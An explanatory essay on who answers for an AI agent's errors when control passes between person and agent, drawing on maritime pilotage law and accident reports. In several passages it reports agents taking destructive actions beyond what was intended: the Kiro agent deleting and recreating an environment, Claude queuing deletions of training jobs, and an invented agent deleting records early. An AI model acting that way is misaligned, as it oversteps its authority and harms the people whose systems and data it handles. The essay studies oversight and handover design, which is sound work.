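# Who answers for an AI agent's error when control passes between human and agent

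## AI agents, ships' pilots and the question they share

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human input. It may write code, query a database or send messages for an hour, then hand the work back to a person, who may later return it. When something goes wrong around one of these changes of control, both sides may have contributed to the error. Ships have a much older version of this arrangement. In port waters, a pilot who knows the area but is not part of the crew directs the ship's movement, while the master, the captain employed by the shipowner, stays in command. People have shared work with AI agents in this way for only a few years, whereas courts, accident investigators and those who train ships' crews have had a long time to work out who should know what, who may step in and who pays.

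### What counts as an AI agent

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI's describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's refers to large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that direct their own processes and tool use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or calling other software. This simpler definition is the useful one for questions of responsibility because it excludes chatbots without tools, which can give bad advice about a database but cannot delete one.

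How much an agent does alone is partly a choice, usually made by the developer (the company that built the model or the agent product) or the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions). In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to work without its user, and they distinguish this from its capability. A very capable agent may have to ask before every action, while a simple one that only runs a calculator may work all day unsupervised.

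Discussions of how long agents work alone can easily confuse task difficulty with running time. The evaluation group METR measures difficulty with a "time horizon", the length of task that an agent is likely to complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. By May 2026 the best agents had exceeded the test's reliable range, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic measured running time in Claude Code, its agent for programming. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds, while stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By August the self-driving company Nuro was leaving research agents to run overnight and reviewing the finished work in the morning.

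### Four states of control

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents has five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the work, and a consultant gives direction while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

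These levels describe what a product allows. Investigating an error also requires knowing what was happening at a given moment, which four states are enough to describe.

| State of control | Who chooses the next action | What the person is doing |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts with the agent's advice | The person | Doing the work and asking for suggestions |
| The person approves each step | The agent proposes, the person decides | Reading each proposed action and allowing or refusing it |
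| The agent acts under watch | The agent | Following the work, ready to stop it or take over |
| The agent acts unwatched | The agent | Something else; may read a log or an alert later |

The overseer is the person who supervises the agent and can stop it or take over from it. Not everyone would count a system that only gives advice as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, includes only systems that reach at least the collaborator level. The state can also change without anyone touching a setting. For example, an agent that its developer built for constant supervision is unwatched as soon as the overseer leaves for a meeting.

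There is little good evidence that step-by-step approval is the safest way to let an agent act. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced it as the default on most paid plans for Claude Code with a classifier, a second program that checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why. Users approved 97% of individual requests, although they rejected 39% of plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers swapped one request per session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers were working in a practice environment with little to lose, so the comparison may overstate the classifier's advantage. Those conditions less easily explain why testers refused about 17% of the dangerous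 commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. After many requests, a person who still formally approves each step may no longer be really reviewing it.

People who let an agent run can still supervise it, though. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, but experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. The agent can also return control to people. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more often than people stopped it, and its newer automatic mode goes back to asking for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

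A handover is a transfer of control that both parties know of and accept, while a takeover is one that a party makes without the other's agreement. Users do not always know when either is due. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

### Who is on a ship's bridge

The bridge is the room from which a ship's crew navigates. The master is in overall charge, an officer of the watch is responsible for navigation during a shift, and a helmsman steers as ordered. In port waters a pilot joins them, and together they make up the bridge team.

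Ports use pilots because a master arriving from another continent cannot know every sandbank and current in the river. In the United States, state and federal rules generally require ships in international trade to take a pilot (compulsory pilotage). The pilot calls out headings, rudder angles and engine speeds, and the crew carries them out under the supervision of the master or the officer of the watch. The pilot has what is called the conduct of the ship (sailors say "the conn"), while the master keeps command.

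The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a recent example of this arrangement in *Grounding of Dry Bulk Carrier Algoma Verity* (2026). The 623-foot ship went up the Delaware River on 8 January 2025 with a cargo of salt. Before it got under way, the master and the pilot held the exchange required for such trips, covering the ship's equipment and handling, the route and its hazards. Later a second pilot came aboard to relieve the first. Within about three minutes, the first pilot had told him that the ship needed a lot of rudder and that he should start his turns early and check them early, and had left the bridge.

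The second pilot found that the ship pulled hard to port. Near Philadelphia he deliberately kept it outside the dredged channel, on the starboard side, because he expected the current to push it back across. The master had noticed the ship outside the channel earlier but said nothing because the water there was deep enough. He said nothing the next time either, and shortly after six in the evening the ship ran aground. It got moving again, still outside the channel, and the master warned the pilot several times over several minutes. Each time the pilot answered that the ship was coming back in. The master told investigators that he was about to take the conn when the ship grounded again, fifteen minutes after the first grounding. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was estimated at $6.6 million.

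The NTSB identified the probable cause as the pilot's manoeuvring, likely the result of expectation bias, which means responding to what one expects instead of what is happening. It added that the master, by staying silent early on, had lost any chance of changing the outcome. Its twenty-page report covers what went wrong almost second by second, but the NTSB did not say who was to blame or who should pay. Its rules exclude both questions, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

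### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the trouble is that the word "responsibility" has several meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means having been a cause of an outcome, though not necessarily the main one. The suggested test is whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Both a storm and a piece of software can pass this test.

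Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. In their framework, an AI system can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and, in their view, it cannot choose to act otherwise. They also ask whether a role is reasonable to give somebody: whether it is clearly described, whether it suits the context, whether the person can actually perform it, and whether it conflicts with the person's other duties.

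Liability is exposure to legal punishment or an order to pay compensation. In a negligence claim, the injured party has to show that the other side owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. A party can also be liable without having been careless. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product under strict liability, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong.

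A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they caused it, had enough control to avoid causing it, and could reasonably have foreseen it. They are to blame only if they also failed in a duty or took less care than people ordinarily expect of each other.

Causing a harm is therefore necessary for liability and for moral responsibility, but not sufficient for either. Porter and colleagues show this with a fictitious collision. An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship by remote control and sees that it is heading for another vessel. Before the operator can act, the link drops and the ship switches to autonomous operation. Its poorly maintained cameras are covered in salt, and its collision-avoidance software cannot identify the obstacle in time. The other vessel's crew expect the crewless ship to follow the collision regulations. By the time they see that it will not, they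 have no room to avoid it, and several of them die in the collision.

The operator's missing command was one of the causes, and avoiding other ships was part of the operator's role. But the operator had no control while the link was down, and so is not morally responsible for the omission unless there was still time to raise an alarm by some other means. The shipowner could have had the cameras cleaned and could have foreseen the possible consequences of neglecting them. For the sake of the example, Porter and colleagues suppose that the successful claim for compensation is against the company that built the ship. The software's failure was the last before the impact, but software cannot be blamed or held liable, so the inquiry must go on to examine people and companies.

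### An invented case: the two million records

Later sections return to the following invented case. An AI agent is moving two million customer records from an old database to a new one, under a plan that an engineer has approved. It queues the deletion of the old copy before confirming that the new copy is complete. At minute 40 it reports a mismatch between the two copies and returns control to the engineer with a two-line summary. The engineer, who has been busy elsewhere, takes over and releases the queue 90 seconds later. The deletion runs, and 60,000 records are lost.

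Four parties are involved besides the agent. The engineer is the overseer. The deployer is the company that employs the engineer and gave the agent its permissions. The developer, a different company, built the agent. The customers are the people whose records are gone.

It was normal for the engineer to approve the plan rather than every step. Anthropic describes a Claude Code feature built for this purpose, which shifts the user's attention from single actions to the overall strategy. But the error here was in the timing of one step. For most of the 40 minutes, the agent was in practice unwatched, regardless of the engineer's job description. At the end the roles reversed, and the engineer acted with two lines of advice from the agent.

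The agent and the engineer both caused the loss of the records. The early deletion destroyed nothing while it waited in the queue, and releasing the queue would have done no harm if the copy had been complete. Responsibility in the other senses is harder to judge. Whether the engineer could have foreseen the loss depends largely on what the two lines said. Whether the role was fair depends on the deployer, if the deployer expected one person to supervise an agent while doing other work. Porter and colleagues warn that the nearest human tends to become a "liability sink", the person who ends up carrying the legal burden for a whole system's failure, partly because that person is the easiest to sue. The engineer, who released the queue, is an obvious candidate.

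Deletions of this kind are rare, but they do occur. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in a sample of about a million were irreversible. It also reports an internal incident in which Claude queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors, and the automatic check flagged them before they ran.

### Who must know, who may step in, who answers

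Both cases raise the question of who must know what when control changes hands. The engineer needed to know that a deletion was waiting and that the copy was incomplete. The second pilot on the Delaware had at least a few minutes with someone who had just been handling the ship. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that passing a decision up to a person achieves nothing if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

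Both cases raise the question of who may step in and when they must. The engineer could have stopped the agent at any point in the 40 minutes. It is less obvious whether the agent should have been able to hold back the release after giving up control, and the plan probably did not cover this. As Mirsky and colleagues observe, people tend to specify the result they want from an agent much more clearly than who has authority over what, and some actions may already be under way when control passes. The master of the Algoma Verity had the authority to take over but was only about to use it when the ship hit the bottom.

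Amazon has already argued in public about who answers for this kind of loss. In December 2025, one of its cloud services, a tool for tracking costs, went down in one region. According to people cited in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, namely misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same effect. Both accounts of the cause may well be right, since the agent's choice could do damage only because somebody's permissions were too broad, but they disagree about whose failure it was. Amazon had developed the agent, deployed it and employed the engineers, and it said that no customer had inquired about the interruption, so nobody had to settle the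 question. In the database case, the developer and the deployer are separate companies, and the customers will want to know which one is responsible.

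## Command and conduct: two kinds of authority over one ship

On the Algoma Verity, the pilot had the conduct of the ship and the master had command. Conduct is the moment-to-moment direction of a ship or task, such as setting a ship's course and speed and deciding when it turns. Command is overall authority over the ship or task, including the authority to appoint, limit or remove whoever is directing it. At sea the master has both and can delegate the conduct to an officer of the watch. In port waters the conduct usually goes to someone from outside the ship, and people disagree about exactly what authority that person has received.

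### What the law means by conduct

British and Canadian statutes, as George Quick quotes them in *Master / Pilot Relationship*, define a pilot as "any person not belonging to a ship who has the conduct thereof". A ship's own officer, even one who knows the harbour well, is therefore not its pilot. The Canadian Royal Commission on Pilotage, a public inquiry that reported in 1968, took "conduct" to mean having "charge and control of navigation", that is, of the ship's movement. It added that someone whom the master uses only as an adviser is not the ship's pilot.

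The commission also warned against confusing conduct with command. In a passage that appears in the Nautical Institute's *Master/Pilot Relationship* (1998), it described conducting a ship as an action and being in command of it as a power. When a master lets a pilot direct the ship, this delegation is "not an abandonment of authority but one way of exercising authority". In the commission's view, whether a pilot really has control of the navigation is a question of fact and not of law, so a licence or a signed form does not settle it and somebody has to look at what happened on the bridge.

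Statutes do not always distinguish "command" from "conduct". Kerryn Woonings's *'The Plot of the Pilot'* (2010) compared the Australian laws of the time. The federal act used nearly the British definition and made a pilot with the conduct of a ship "subject to the authority of the master". Western Australia defined pilotage as being "in charge or command of" a vessel but also made the pilot subject to the master's authority, so a pilot there could have "command" under the statute without having what sailors mean by the word.

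### Power and authority

Quick also distinguishes power, the ability to act, from authority, the right to act. A person can have either without the other. At sea the master has both. Quick argues that when the ship enters pilotage waters, the law transfers the authority to direct its movement to the pilot, but the master keeps the power because the crew work for the master. The two must therefore agree before the ship moves, since the pilot needs the crew to move it and the master cannot lawfully move it without the pilot.

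A pilot has authority over the rudder but depends on the crew to carry out his orders, which becomes clear when cooperation breaks down. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *The operational relationship between ship masters/watchkeeping officers and marine pilots* (1995) includes a complaint from a pilot who could tell from the rudder indicator that captains had several times given the helmsman different orders from his. Over 23 years, he wrote, this had nearly caused some collisions and groundings.

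The Royal Commission used "power" to mean the master's right to command, while Quick uses it to mean ability alone. Quick's sense is more useful for machines, which can have a great deal of ability without any rights.

They also disagree about where a pilot's authority comes from. The commission holds that the master delegates it, while Quick holds that the law transfers it. A master who only delegates authority can presumably take it back. In a 1986 case that Woonings discusses, Chief Justice Gibbs of the High Court of Australia saw some truth in both positions. In his view, the pilot performs an independent duty that the law imposes, but the pilot's power also comes at least partly from the shipowner.

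Quick was not neutral, since he wrote as an officer of a maritime union with pilot members, during an argument with tanker owners over how ships should manage their pilots. His account gives pilots a good deal of independence from the people who pay for them. But he quotes statutes and judgments at length, and for North America they mostly support his account.

### The dispute over whether a pilot is an adviser

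Some ships' logs describe a passage under pilotage as proceeding to "master's orders and pilot's advice". Taken literally, the phrase means the pilot recommends and the master decides. A page on shipinspection.eu states this as the rule everywhere except the Panama Canal. The page is unsigned and cites no law to support it, but some masters hold the same view. One told the Transportation Safety Board of Canada that a pilot "is there as an advisor only".

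Another master acted on it in Hong Kong, where pilotage was compulsory. According to the pilot's account, which the local pilots' association sent to the Nautical Institute, the pilot asked the second officer for dead slow ahead to ease the strain on the anchor chain. The master rebuked the pilot for not going through him. He insisted that the pilot was there to assist, that the master could give any order, and that this was company policy. The pilot eventually tried to get the harbour's traffic controllers to reason with the master over the radio.

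Insurers' guidance gives the master greater authority without quite calling the pilot an adviser. *The relationship between the pilot and the bridge team* (2025), from the marine insurer Skuld, reminds masters that they hold "the ultimate authority" and are legally responsible for the ship, including what the pilot does. For emergencies, it recommends telling the pilot "I am taking control", which suggests that the pilot is more than an adviser.

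The adviser view has firmer support in continental European law. Quick quotes the legal scholar David Bederman, who found that most European nations treated even a legally required pilot as an adviser who never superseded the master. At least one European waterway still has a rule of this kind. *Towing & Navigation*, the rules of the Corinth Canal in Greece, lets a master allow the pilot to give steering orders directly when the ship needs a very rapid manoeuvre, though the master stays responsible. This permission would be unnecessary if pilots there normally gave such orders themselves.

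North American law, by contrast, gives the pilot control of the ship's navigation. According to Quick, no American court has ever held that compulsory pilotage is advisory. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1894 that "the whole conduct of the navigation" temporarily belongs to the pilot, while the master must still see to the safety of the ship. In 1933 the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the crew must obey a pilot's orders as if they were the master's, while the master remained in command of the vessel "as distinguished from its navigation".

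The Royal Commission reasoned that nobody in a narrow channel has time to receive advice, think it over and then issue an order: "The first course a ship is committed to is frequently the last." The commission thought that if anyone on the bridge is an adviser, it is the master, who tells the pilot about the ship's peculiarities.

Another reason, according to Quick, is that a port wants somebody on board who will refuse to take a foolish risk to save a shipowner money. Pilots who see themselves as advisers might go along with a plan they consider unsafe, reasoning that the master will answer for accepting it. Skuld worries about the opposite mistake, in which a crew assume the pilot has complete control and stop watching.

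Separating command from conduct resolves much of this dispute. The log entry is right that the master can overrule the pilot in some circumstances, which is a matter of command, but it is usually wrong about who chooses the next heading, at least in North America. Some disagreement remains, because a master who can reject any order at will has more authority than one who may displace the pilot only for incapacity or clear danger. The commission called how legislation describes the arrangement "a question of semantics", which seems too dismissive given the scene in Hong Kong.

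### The duties that stay with the ship

Under an international watchkeeping rule from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, a pilot's presence does not relieve the master or the officer of the watch of their duties for the safety of the ship. The master and the pilot must exchange information about navigation procedures, local conditions and the ship's characteristics. The master and the officer of the watch must also cooperate closely with the pilot and keep an accurate check on the ship's position and movement.

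This is compatible with either view of the pilot, since it doesn't specify who gives the helm orders. It also covers the officer of the watch, who is not in command and, with a pilot aboard, normally does not have the conduct either, but still has to know where the ship is. A person can therefore have serious duties during an operation that others direct and command. An engineer whose employer has put an AI agent to work is in roughly the same position.

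### Three hard cases

**The Panama Canal.** The Panama Canal Authority's navigation regulation, *Agreement No. 360* (2019), gives the assigned pilot "control of the navigation and movement of the vessel". The crew administer the ship, practise good seamanship and are responsible for relaying and carrying out the pilot's orders correctly and on time. The master or a qualified officer must be on the bridge and keep the pilot informed about how the ship handles. Craft shorter than 20 metres normally get a "transit advisor" instead of a pilot, who explains the procedures to the crew.

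Panama's rule about control is fairly ordinary on the North American view, though people often treat Panama as the great exception. Its rule about compensation is more unusual, because elsewhere the shipowner generally pays for a pilot's mistakes. Under Panamanian law, the canal authority compensates a ship for damage in transit if the authority's board of inspectors finds that negligence by the authority or its workers caused the damage, and the authority accepts the finding. Any fault by the ship's side reduces the award in proportion. When the United States ran the canal, the law tied payment to conduct even more directly. OpenJurist's *22 USC 3771* reproduces a provision on damage in the locks that capped payment at $50,000 if no canal pilot had control of the ship, unless another ship under a canal pilot's control had caused the damage.

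The canal also shows how far a pilot's control can extend into what looks like the master's command. In 2013, several masters were reluctant to let trainee pilots manoeuvre their ships under a qualified pilot's supervision (Maritime Professional, 2013). The canal replied by citing the pilot's control of navigation, which it apparently read as allowing the pilot to let somebody else handle the ship even if the master objects. Compulsory pilotage already takes away the master's choice of pilot, and this reading further reduces the master's say over who handles the ship.

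In August 1990 the chemical tanker *Lake Anina* left its berth in Montreal with a pilot aboard, in waters where pilotage was compulsory. The master kept the conduct because he knew how the ship behaved and thought he was better suited to turn it downstream. He counted on the pilot for advice, but the two had never settled what kind of help the pilot would give. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, they had different ideas about the helm and engine movements that the turn required. The master's prevailed, and the ship grounded outside the channel, over a pipeline buried in the riverbed.

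On the Royal Commission's reading, nobody was acting as the Lake Anina's pilot, even though a licensed pilot was on the bridge. Canada's Pilotage Act, as it then stood, made a licensed pilot "who has the conduct of a ship" responsible to the master for its safe navigation, so whether the pilot had that duty depended on who was directing the turn. Quick would say the ship was not complying with the pilotage law.

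Masters may sometimes be right to handle their own ships with a pilot beside them. Another pilot told the Canadian board that on many Canadian ships the captain did most of the ship handling and used him for local knowledge. He said this was closer to teamwork than standing next to a captain who only watched. The arrangement on the Lake Anina might have worked if both men had understood it.

The *Cuauhtémoc*, a Mexican Navy sail training ship, left a Manhattan pier on 17 May 2025 and struck the Brooklyn Bridge about nine minutes after letting go its lines. Two people died and 19 were injured. Professional Mariner's *NTSB releases first report on fatal Brooklyn Bridge strike* describes how orders reached the controls. The docking pilot stood with the captain on an open deck above the enclosed bridge. When the pilot gave an order, the captain acknowledged it and translated it into Spanish for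 a crew member on the deck below, who relayed it to others inside. They then entered it at the controls.

Once the ship had backed clear of its berth, the pilot gave orders to stop and then to go ahead, dead slow at first. The ship kept accelerating backwards and hit the bridge at about 5.9 knots. The preliminary report does not explain why. The orders may not have reached the controls, or the machinery may not have responded. Investigators were examining the propulsion and control systems, as well as the crew's training and procedures. In June 2025, Good Morning America (2025) reported that the NTSB had not determined a cause and that a final report could take more than a year.

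Whatever the cause, the pilot had the right to order the ship ahead but could not make it go. Crews normally relay orders on a ship, and the Panama regulation makes them answerable for doing it properly. It also requires ships longer than 76 metres to log every engine order both on the bridge and in the engine room, so that anyone can compare the order sent with the order received. If conduct is a question of fact, a pilot whose orders do not reach the propeller no longer has conduct of the ship, and may not know it.

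### Permissions and instructions

An AI agent's power comes from its permissions, the credentials and access rights that determine what it can do, while its authority comes from its instructions, which determine what it may do. An agent with full rights to a company's database can delete any table in it, including those nobody asked it to touch. An agent told to move a table but given no access to the new server has the authority to move it but not the power, and will have to stop and ask.

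Amazon's account of the Kiro outage fits this distinction. The company blamed misconfigured access controls, in effect claiming that somebody had given the agent too much power, whatever authority it had. In the invented database case, if the approved plan allowed deletion only after a complete check, the agent had the power to queue the deletion early but not the authority.

On a ship, the pilot gives steering orders but cannot turn the wheel, and Quick regards this separation as a safety measure. An agent that acts unwatched is both pilot and helmsman, because it decides on a command and runs it with no crew in between who might hesitate. Step-by-step approval separates the roles again by leaving the decision to run the command with a person. Requiring a credential that the agent does not have for any irreversible deletion also separates them. Instructions alone do not, because an agent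 told not to touch the old copy can still delete it.

Command over an agent is also divided among more people than command over a ship. The deployer chooses the agent and can withdraw it. The overseer can stop it but may have had no say in which agent was chosen or how much access it received. A ship's master typically holds more of these powers than the overseer does, so the overseer's job looks more like that of an officer of the watch than a master's.

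### Agent as pilot, person as pilot, AI as co-pilot

An agent resembles a ship's pilot in that it comes from outside the organisation and directs the work, while the people who let it in keep command. In this comparison, an engineer who mentions that one old table has duplicate entries is like the Royal Commission's master pointing out the peculiarities of his ship. But a pilot is there for local knowledge, and when an agent does the work, it is often the engineer who has that knowledge. The agent may know databases in general far better than the engineer and know nothing about this one.

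That makes the reverse comparison attractive too. An agent does the routine part of a task alone, meets a problem it cannot resolve, and calls in a person who knows the local conditions. The person directs the difficult part, and the agent carries out the orders. Here the person is the pilot and the agent is something like the crew. On Porter and colleagues' account, an AI system has no legal duties, so the agent cannot be the master and command stays with the deployer. A task can switch from one arrangement to the other and back within an hour.

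Neither matches the copilot metaphor that the software industry made popular. In 2023 Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz, researchers at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants under the name Copilot, published *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. They wanted the user to be the pilot, with ultimate control and responsibility, and the AI to have a well-defined supporting role, because reliance on automation in aviation had eroded pilots' vigilance and skill. In shipping terms, their user has both command and conduct.

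| Arrangement | Command | Conduct | Who carries out the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship under pilotage | Master | Pilot | Crew |
| Agent as pilot | Deployer, partly through the overseer | Agent | Usually the agent itself |
| Person as pilot | Deployer | Person | Agent |
| AI as co-pilot (Sellen and Horvitz) | User | User | User, with the AI's help |

Calling an AI product a "co-pilot" implies that the user keeps the conduct. That was true of most assistants in 2023, which suggested text or code and waited. But real co-pilots often have the conduct, because on an airliner the co-pilot regularly flies the aircraft while the captain remains in command. An agent that runs for an hour on its own also has the conduct, whatever the product is called.

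### When advice becomes conduct

An agent that proposes every step and waits for approval is formally an adviser, but if the person always approves, it is less clear who is directing the work.

The acceptance rate cannot show whether advice has become conduct, because a master might agree with nearly all of a good pilot's orders and still check each one against the chart. What happens when the recommendation is bad is more revealing. Anthropic's testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through, so the proposal usually determined what happened. The advice had become conduct, even though a person still had the formal decision.

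By this test, a recommendation remains advice as long as the person would have noticed and refused a wrong one. It becomes conduct when the person no longer has the time, information or habit of checking needed to do that. This can happen at one level of a task but not another. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single requests, which suggests that many of them were still choosing the overall approach after they had stopped directing the individual steps.

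A more formal line would at least be easy to apply, and it would give the person at the controls a reason to keep thinking. Woonings considers a pilot who radios directions from the shore to a master who follows them. The general assumption is that pilotage begins only when the pilot is on board, so these directions are only advice, and the master can choose how to comply. She found no Australian case or statute on a pilot's negligence in this situation. The master in her example can check the directions by looking out of the window, but someone who approves a database command often sees only what the agent has chosen to display, and so has much less information to base a decision on.

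The Canadian master who called the pilot "an advisor only" was complaining that officers "often take the pilot's word as gospel". If they did, the pilots on those ships had the conduct, and the officers were wrong about who was steering. The agent in the database case may also have had the conduct. If the two-line summary recommended releasing the queue, and the engineer would have released it regardless of the mismatch, the agent was still directing the task 90 seconds after handing it back.

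## Handover: what must happen for control to pass

After minute 40, the engineer in the database case had the controls but may not have been choosing what happened next. A complete handover has four parts: one party announces the handover in advance, the receiver gets the information needed to carry on, the receiver accepts, and from a definite time only one named party chooses what happens next.

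On a ship, a master taking over from the officer of the watch says "I now have the conn", and the officer confirms, "You now have the conn". *Marine Investigation Report M13C0071*, from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, includes this wording, which the International Maritime Organization has suggested. The master's arrival on the bridge does not by itself transfer control, since the master may only have come up to look at the weather. The exchange is a form of closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms it. It covers the announcement, the acceptance and the time, but includes no information about the ship, so a pilot and a master also need a longer conversation.

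### What the master and the pilot tell each other

IMO's *Recommendations on training and certification and on operational procedures for maritime pilots* (2004) set out the minimum for this conversation, known as the master–pilot exchange. The master gives the pilot a completed pilot card and data on the ship's rate of turn at different speeds, turning circles and stopping distances. They agree in general terms on the plan for the passage, including what they will do if it goes wrong. They discuss the weather, depth of water, tidal currents and traffic, and anything unusual about the ship, such as odd handling, engine trouble, faulty navigation equipment or a crew with limited abilities.

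Officer of the Watch's *Standard Bridge Checklist* (2016) adds practical matters such as radio reporting, tugs, berthing, fenders and any change of pilots on the way. It also has the crew check that everyone's responsibilities are defined and understood. But first, as soon as the pilot arrives, the crew must report the ship's heading, speed, engine setting and draught (how deep it sits in the water). This order makes sense because the ship is already moving and the pilot needs its heading at once, whereas details such as the turning circle can wait a few minutes.

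The master fills in the pilot card. IMO's *Provision and Display of Manoeuvring Information on Board Ships* (1987) introduced the card in its present role, and *MGN 301 (M+F) Amendment 1*, from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, still recommended it in January 2025. Northport's *Pilot Card* (2023) is a typical example. Much of it is a list of equipment to mark as checked and ready: the anchors, the whistle, two radars, the echo sounder, the engine telegraph, and the steering gear with the number of power units in use. The compass entry has a space for the compass's error. Separate boxes cover operational defects and other important details, such as how much of the ship's side the wind can push against. Besides these facts about the ship, the card records which equipment the pilot has permission to handle.

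The Northport card has a line for the pilot's acknowledgement. The international pilots' association, IMPA (2021), reminds its members that they are not obliged to sign such a card, because somebody could read the signature as confirming that the information is accurate. A pilot who has just come aboard can confirm receiving the card but can hardly vouch for the echo sounder. The same problem arises when a person clicks "accept" on an agent's report. The click shows that the message arrived, but a lawyer may later argue that it also confirmed the report's accuracy.

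In the 1990s, some masters told the Transportation Safety Board of Canada that they doubted cards were much use and preferred to talk. They said pilots might have no time to read a card, and at night would have to leave the bridge to find a particular figure on it. IMPA's *The Pilot Card* (2022) raises the idea of an electronic card with selectable tabs, which might make a figure easier to find, but somebody would still have to look for it.

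The Canadian board also wanted pilotage authorities to publish passage plans so that a ship's officers could follow what the pilot was doing. The Department of Transport refused, partly on legal grounds and partly because wind, current, ice and traffic change so much that a plan would have "limited, if any, practical value". The board accepted that pilots would depart from any plan but thought they could still say what they intended. The board's view seems right, and it is compatible with pilots' own guidance, in which IMPA calls a passage plan a basic indication of preferred intention. An officer who knows the pilot's intention can at least notice when the ship departs from it and ask why.

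In 1995 the board recommended requiring a formal exchange whenever a pilot starts work in compulsory pilotage waters. It had found that on some ships the exchange was just a handshake, and that masters and pilots disagreed about how often proper briefings took place.

### Handovers with a part missing

The Swedish ship Concert Express entered Halifax Harbour in dense fog on 7 June 1992, with a pilot directing it. Nobody had discussed a complete plan for entering the harbour. As the pilot took the ship around an anchored vessel, the master did not understand the pilot's intentions until they were close to a critical position, and the ship grounded with extensive damage to its bottom. The pilot clearly had the conduct of the ship, but the master lacked the information he needed to contribute in time.

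No one clearly announced the change of control before the tanker Enerchem Fusion ran aground. Ship-history newsletters archived by OurOntario date the grounding to 20 July 1990 and place it in the Saguenay River, which flows into the St. Lawrence. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's report connected it with several other serious accidents on the two rivers. In each, the master had taken the conduct of the ship while a licensed pilot was on the bridge, without effectively communicating that he meant to do so. The Lake Anina grounded in similar confusion sixteen days after the Enerchem Fusion.

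The board's remedy was to establish any transfer "clearly and unambiguously before commencing a critical manoeuvre". A pilot who does not know that the master has taken over may go on planning the next turn, while the master may assume that the pilot would speak up about any danger. Each may then rely on the other for something neither is doing. The timing of the transfer matters as much as its clarity, because the pilot and master have the least attention to spare during the turn itself. The board was also concerned about poor teamwork and masters' lack of local knowledge, so clearer announcements alone might not have prevented all of these accidents.

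An announcement that nobody accepts can be just as confusing. On the evening of 6 November 2013, the cargo ship Claude A. Desgagnes was approaching the Iroquois Lock on the St. Lawrence Seaway. The pilot planned to slow it by dragging an anchor along the bottom, a common practice there. He had explained the plan to the officer of the watch before the master came to the bridge, and later described it to the master in broad terms. The master asked for clarification, but they did not discuss it further. The master had once worked for a company that banned using anchors in such shallow water except in an emergency, and he wanted to slow the ship with the engine instead.

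At 22:59 the pilot asked the master to drop the anchor, but he did not. The pilot then told him to take command and control of the ship. Nobody repeated or confirmed the instruction, and both men kept giving orders to the helmsman, who at one point decided to follow the master's. The pilot also gave engine orders to the master, who carried them out and repeated them back. Seven minutes after the attempted transfer, the ship struck the wall leading to the lock, then crossed the channel and ran aground. There were no injuries, but the Seaway stayed closed to downbound ships for more than 15 hours.

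In this report, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada attributed the collision to the lack of agreement about how to slow the ship, and treated the confused transfer as a risk, not a cause. Even so, with a proper handover, one of the two men could have tried his own method without the other working against it. Instead, the helmsman had to settle who had conduct of the ship. The pilot and the master had gone through a detailed checklist at the start of the trip, but it did not cover the anchor manoeuvre. Under IMO's guidance, this exchange of information continues until the pilot's work ends, but on this ship it had effectively stopped when there was most to discuss.

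### Four ways control passes between a person and an agent

An AI agent may begin a transfer itself because it is stuck or has found something it should not decide alone. It can announce the transfer and supply whatever information its developer chooses, but often nobody accepts. If the agent posts a message and stops, and nobody reads the message for an hour, nobody is in control during that hour. This would be alarming on a ship, which keeps moving, but it may be harmless for a database job if nothing is still running or scheduled to run. Mirsky and colleagues therefore want the software that coordinates agents to track responsibilities and outstanding commitments as well as progress.

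A transfer is a takeover when the person begins it by interrupting the agent, because the agent doesn't have to agree. The person knows who is in charge but may not know what the agent was halfway through. A command the agent started on another machine can keep running after the agent stops. Information can also be lost when the person hands the work back. If an engineer repairs a table by hand and then just tells the agent to continue, the agent may act on outdated information about the table.

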